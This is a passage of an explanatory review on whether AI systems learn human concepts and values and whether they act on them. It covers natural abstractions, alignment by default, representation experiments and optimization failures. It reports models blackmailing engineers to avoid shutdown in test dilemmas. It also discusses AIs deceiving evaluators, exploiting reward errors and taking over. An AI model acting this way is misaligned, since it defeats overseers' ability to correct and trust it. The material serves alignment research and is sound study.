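3. An AI system that learns to predict people will therefore represent them in a simple, usable form.
4. Further training on what people want will make the system act on that representation.
5. The system will keep acting on it in unfamiliar situations, even when it searches hard for the best option.

Measurements of concept geometry are relevant to claims 1 to 3 because those claims are about having concepts. The measurements provide little evidence about claims 4 and 5, which are about what a system does.

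### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The case for shared concepts starts from the fact that most details don't matter at a distance. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer who wants to know how it will affect the rest of the machine needs only its angle of rotation. If X is the full state of a system and Y is something far away from it, a good summary f keeps everything in X that helps predict Y:

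P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The same summary should also work for many choices of Y. For example, an astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a mass when calculating the orbit of any of its planets.

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, divides it into three claims: most physical systems have summaries that contain far less information than a full description, people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and a wide range of minds, including neural networks, learn roughly the same ones. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. For instance, the world might have compact summaries that machines find but people don't use.

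A weaker version of the hypothesis allows different minds to use different concepts from a limited stock of useful ones. People who have never encountered snow may have no concept of it, but they would quickly recognize it as a kind of thing if they moved somewhere snowy. This version is easier to believe but gives less reason to expect AI to share human values, because an AI might use concepts that people could learn but don't have.

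The evidence on convergence fits the weaker version better, since models trained on text and on images agree mostly on coarse structure. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* adds that models converge on the human-scale world as seen through people's instruments and theories, rather than on reality's own divisions. This weakens the claim that any mind would find the same concepts. It is less of a problem for the hope that AI will share human values, because someone who asks a model to be fair doesn't care whether it learned fairness from the structure of the world or from people's writing. The source matters more if future systems learn less from people and more from trial and error.

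### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied the hypothesis to values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He asks the reader to imagine a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But no one could identify which part of it is their values, so no one could tell an AI to pursue them.

The same would be true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction. Wentworth argues that this happens because a network can't track every molecule and has to rely on summaries. He expects "human" to be one of these summaries and to include information about human values, just as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple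 representation of human values.

*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* gives a more concrete reason for optimism. A model that predicts internet text has to predict how people treat one another, and much of that depends on things like kindness, honor and betrayal. The model's versions of these concepts would be fuzzy, as people's are, but it is hard to think of a simpler set that would predict people's behavior equally well.

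Developers would still have to get the AI to pursue the human values it represents. Any feedback they use is only a proxy for what people want. If people rate an AI's answers, for example, the AI could learn to give good answers or to give answers that raters approve of, and the two differ whenever raters make mistakes. Wentworth hopes that the AI settles on the human values it already represents because they are a simple way to explain the ratings. This requires feedback that is good enough to point the AI to those values but too noisy for it to learn exactly how the raters go wrong. Wentworth warns that no feedback may meet both conditions. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how training can fit an AI's motives to its reward so closely that the AI exploits the reward's errors, for instance by forcing people to give it good ratings.

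Wentworth gave this second stage a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, assuming that the AI has a simple representation of human values. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 7 to 14 percent, and his overall estimate was about 10 percent, or perhaps half that in the long term. He thought it would most likely fail because developers would try many systems and keep the ones that seemed to behave well, which would select for the appearance of good behavior.

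These are one person's guesses from before today's chat assistants. But developers do now train models to predict text and then train them further on human feedback, much as he outlined. In his estimates, there is more doubt about getting an AI to act on human values than about getting it to represent them.

In a later comment, Wentworth gave at least 85 percent probability to the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. Two people can share the concept of liberty, for example, and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. An AI could likewise share all the concepts people use to argue about values without having a single representation of what people value overall. The study by Zheng, Ren and colleagues fits this distinction between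 shared concepts and shared values, since people who sorted the same moral statements fell into three groups with different viewpoints.

*Convergence of abstractions*, a description of a research program, proposes building an AI around the part of its world model that represents human values. It is similarly cautious, calling this a possible stage in a longer process and far from a sufficient plan.

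### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a less ambitious alternative. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because that shape helps them swim fast. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. The hypothesis is that learners likewise form the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and may form different ones if either changes.

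Nearly all learners need to compress information. An exact physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position and motion take only a handful. According to the post, almost any learner should therefore arrive at the concept of an object. Other concepts may depend on how a system is built.

Its main example comes from image classifiers. A classifier may label ordinary photographs of apples correctly, but a change that people can barely see can make it label an apple as a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches the human one only on natural photographs. A design choice made classifiers' concepts more human-like. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, which made them much harder to fool, and people could understand the changes that still fooled them. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added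 a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow.

The same might be true of an AI's concept of good. If this concept is natural in the strong sense, training on human data may lead capable AIs to something close to real goodness, and it would be safer to let them make important decisions. If it is only convergent, an AI could agree with people in a huge number of familiar cases and diverge once much depends on its judgment. The post leaves open which is true, and it would be hard to find out with ordinary tests because both possibilities predict good behavior in familiar cases.

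Readers of the post disagreed about how different the two hypotheses are. One replied that the important pressures, to predict well and to use resources efficiently, apply to almost any mind, which would make the convergence much less fragile. But the same reader guessed that different kinds of minds would not converge on "good" as people know it. Another suggested that human ideas of good come from living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so an intelligent species that lived like ants might not share them.

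A third reader distinguished moral instincts from moral concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, but they understand both ideas. This supports the idea that an AI without human instincts can learn human moral concepts, but it also shows that having a concept determines little about motives.

### Do human-like representations help?

Sharing human representations could make human values easier for an AI to learn, even if it doesn't guarantee that the AI will have them. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another.

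The learner was a simple program with a fixed table of similarities between actions. For each version of the program, the researchers took the table from a different language model. The program estimated the scores of new actions from the scores of actions it had already tried:

estimated scores = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y holds the scores received so far, K holds the similarities among the actions tried, and K* holds the similarities between those actions and the new ones. A program whose table puts stealing candy close to stealing a wallet will avoid both after a penalty for one. If the table puts stealing candy close to buying candy, a penalty for stealing candy will make the program avoid buying it too.

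The program practiced on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds. In each round it chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the human rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Programs with more human-like tables chose more moral actions on average, with a correlation of 0.63 between the human-likeness of the table and the average morality of the choices. Similarities between practiced and new actions mattered most, and the correlation rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only those. They found broadly the same for eight other qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The exception was how difficult an action is, where a human-like table gave no significant benefit.

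The evidence that human-like representations make learning safer is weaker. During practice on morality, compassion, integrity or loyalty, programs with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices (those scoring below 50). The correlations were small (0.10 to 0.22), and the programs with more human-like tables still had higher average scores.

Two further checks support a causal effect. When Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's table toward the human one, performance improved. They also tried a table in which the similarity of actions depended only on the length of their descriptions. When learning about morality, a program using that table made 594 bad choices in 1,000 rounds, compared with 38 for one using the human table. When the reward was the length of the description instead, the length table worked better, so human-like similarities help with learning human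 values but not with every task.

The effect was much smaller when nine chat models did a similar task in words, with correlations of 0.10 for average score and −0.16 for immoral choices. Most of the chat models made almost no immoral choices, which left little room for improvement. A more basic limitation is that the researchers built the simple program to seek a high score, so the experiment shows only that shared concepts help a system learn what people approve of if it is already built to seek their approval.

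In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that such alignment benefits vision models. Google DeepMind announced the method in November 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The researchers argue that vision networks handle close relations, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. An ordinary network might put lizards close to plants, for instance, because the photographs have similar colors and textures.

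The researchers first adjusted one large network to fit people's odd-one-out choices among THINGS photographs. They then had that network judge many new triplets and trained other networks to reproduce its judgments. On a new set of human choices between broadly different things, these networks' accuracy rose from 36–57 percent to 66–69 percent. They could exceed the 62 percent rate at which people agreed with one another because the test counted the majority's answer as correct. Most of the networks improved less on choices between things in the same category.

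The adjusted networks also generalized better. When they learned each category from one labeled example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy at recognizing pets rose 2.7-fold. On natural photographs that tend to fool networks, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. Some of these gains may come from copying a large network rather than from the human judgments it had learned.

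Muttenthaler and colleagues' results show that representations can be made more human-like, but they count against the idea that this happens by default. The networks did not match people on broad relations until the researchers trained them on human judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, did only about as well as the better networks without this training. Networks that had learned in different ways also had quite different representations before the training and much more similar ones afterward, so here training on human judgments caused the convergence.

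### Would more capable systems have alien concepts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), current training methods give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward, such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent AI could take over and bring that world about. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

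Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, thinks the comparison leaves out an important difference. Evolution couldn't make people care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns early in its training what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean, so later training can use those concepts. Studies of models' internal states often find concepts that people recognize, though Carlsmith concedes that researchers are more likely to notice those. He adds that people who count a model's strange behavior as evidence of alien motives should count its good behavior in new situations as evidence against such motives.

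Carlsmith still considers it quite plausible that AI motives are and will remain alien, but he mainly replies that this need not be fatal. An AI's values have to be exactly right if it will reshape the world with nobody able to correct it, but he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be safe with motives that differ from people's, as long as it behaves safely in the situations it meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

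This is a good answer to the claim that any strangeness leads to disaster. It doesn't show that AIs will be reliable enough in practice, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. He says alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives.

A separate worry is that more capable systems won't need human concepts. If minds use summaries because they can't keep track of everything, a system with far greater capacity might use fewer of them, or different ones. In an extreme version, an AI predicts a philosopher's moral judgments by simulating quantum fields. It gets every judgment right while the philosopher is present, but it may have learned to predict the sound waves in a particular room, or the contents of a computer that stores the philosopher's writings. When the AI acts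 where no philosopher is present, its idea of what the philosopher would approve of may not match anything a person would recognize.

No real computer could run such a simulation, as those who use the example know. The example shows only that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee human concepts. Real systems have limited capacity, so they have to summarize, and most learn from human text. Even so, greater capability doesn't automatically make concepts more human-like. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, some much smaller models agreed with people's judgments of objects more than GPT-5.4 did.

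### What happens under strong optimization

Concepts that match well on average can still fail when an AI uses them to search for the best possible option. Suppose an AI scores plans by how good it thinks they are for people, and its scores correlate at 0.9 with the plans' true value. That would be a closer match than most of those researchers have measured between models and people. Measure both quantities in standard deviations above the average. If the true values and the errors in the scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

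expected true value = 0.9 × score

A plan that scores 5 standard deviations above average is therefore worth 4.5 on average, which is close to its score. Only about one plan in 3.5 million scores that high.

The outcome is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that most are small but very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes such errors (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). The true values are still normally distributed, and the overall correlation is still 0.9.

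| Plan's score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.4 |

When an AI gives a plan a very high score, the plan may be exceptionally good or the AI may have badly misjudged it. If the AI's errors are heavy-tailed, huge misjudgments are much more common than exceptionally good plans, so misjudgment becomes the more likely explanation as the score rises. An AI that keeps searching for higher scores will therefore eventually find plans that are, on average, hardly better than random ones.

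The two kinds of error are not visibly different at 2 standard deviations, so tests on fairly ordinary plans wouldn't reveal which kind an AI makes. The result also depends on how true value is distributed. If exceptionally good plans were as common as huge errors, a high score would be more trustworthy.

Nobody seems to have measured how the errors in AI value concepts are distributed. A classifier's mistaking apples for toasters is a bad sign, because it shows that a search can find enormous errors that almost never occur in ordinary photographs. But a classifier's concepts differ from a language model's, and training on several resolutions made those errors much harder to find.

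How an AI uses a concept also matters. Carlsmith wants AIs to use concepts such as honesty mainly to reject actions. An AI that refuses to lie needs only to recognize lies reliably, so a slightly unusual idea of honesty may do little harm. An AI that looks for the most honest action possible is in the same position as the AI in the table. Refusing bad actions isn't a complete solution, because an AI with strong long-term goals may look for a harmful plan that its rules fail to exclude. That search would again favor plans that the AI has misjudged.

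### Knowing a value without acting on it

An AI that represents human values perfectly could use that knowledge to help people or to manipulate them. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust to exploit it. Carlsmith writes that an AI can know what human value concepts mean "without being motivated by them". He argues only that having these concepts early in training makes them more likely to shape the AI's motives.

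Value representations can affect what models do, as Zhang and colleagues showed by steering models toward particular values. But a model may not give those values the same weight without that steering.

Anthropic's work on its Claude models gives more direct evidence that a model can represent human moral judgments without acting on them. In 2025, the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. A failure to represent those judgments is an unlikely explanation, because even a small open model's moral ratings closely matched people's in Cho and colleagues' study.

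In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from making the decision. Models also behaved better after training on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

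Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary, reports that 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test. It also reports that training on responses with ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 3 percent.

These results are some of the best evidence for claim 4. A natural reading is that the models already had the relevant moral concepts, and practice reasoning with those concepts connected them to the models' own choices. The advice may also have worked better simply because it covered more varied situations than the test-like cases.

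However, the benefits of the test-like training did not carry over to the audits. This suggests that a model can have a general concept of honesty and still be honest only in the kinds of situations its training covered, a limitation that a test of concept geometry would not detect.

Understanding people's values can also make deception easier. To fool its evaluators, an AI has to predict what they will approve of, and it can do this better if it has learned human values well. If its goal differs from those values, closer agreement with humans on concepts would make it harder to catch. But such a goal may be less likely to develop in an AI that already represents human values well, because it has less need to learn a substitute for them during training.

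### What shared concepts make easier

Shared concepts are still useful for making AI safe. They let a company tell an AI not to deceive its customers without trying to list every possible deception. Wynn and colleagues' experiment shows that they also help with feedback, since a penalty for one action can teach a system about others it has never tried.

Shared concepts also make it easier to see what is happening inside a model. A linear probe for deception can work only if the model represents deception in a reasonably simple way, and a person can name what a neuron or direction represents only if it resembles a human concept. Wentworth suggests in *Alignment By Default* that researchers might locate a network's representation of human values this way, but he warns that they might not recognize it because nobody yet knows what form it would take.

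A system that divides up situations as people do is also easier to oversee, because people can better predict how it will treat a new case and can test the cases where they expect trouble. The adjusted vision networks tended to be least certain about the triplets that people took longest to judge. For comparisons between broadly different things, the adjustment raised the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Such a system could be more useful to an overseer because it would be more likely to flag for human help the cases that people also find difficult.
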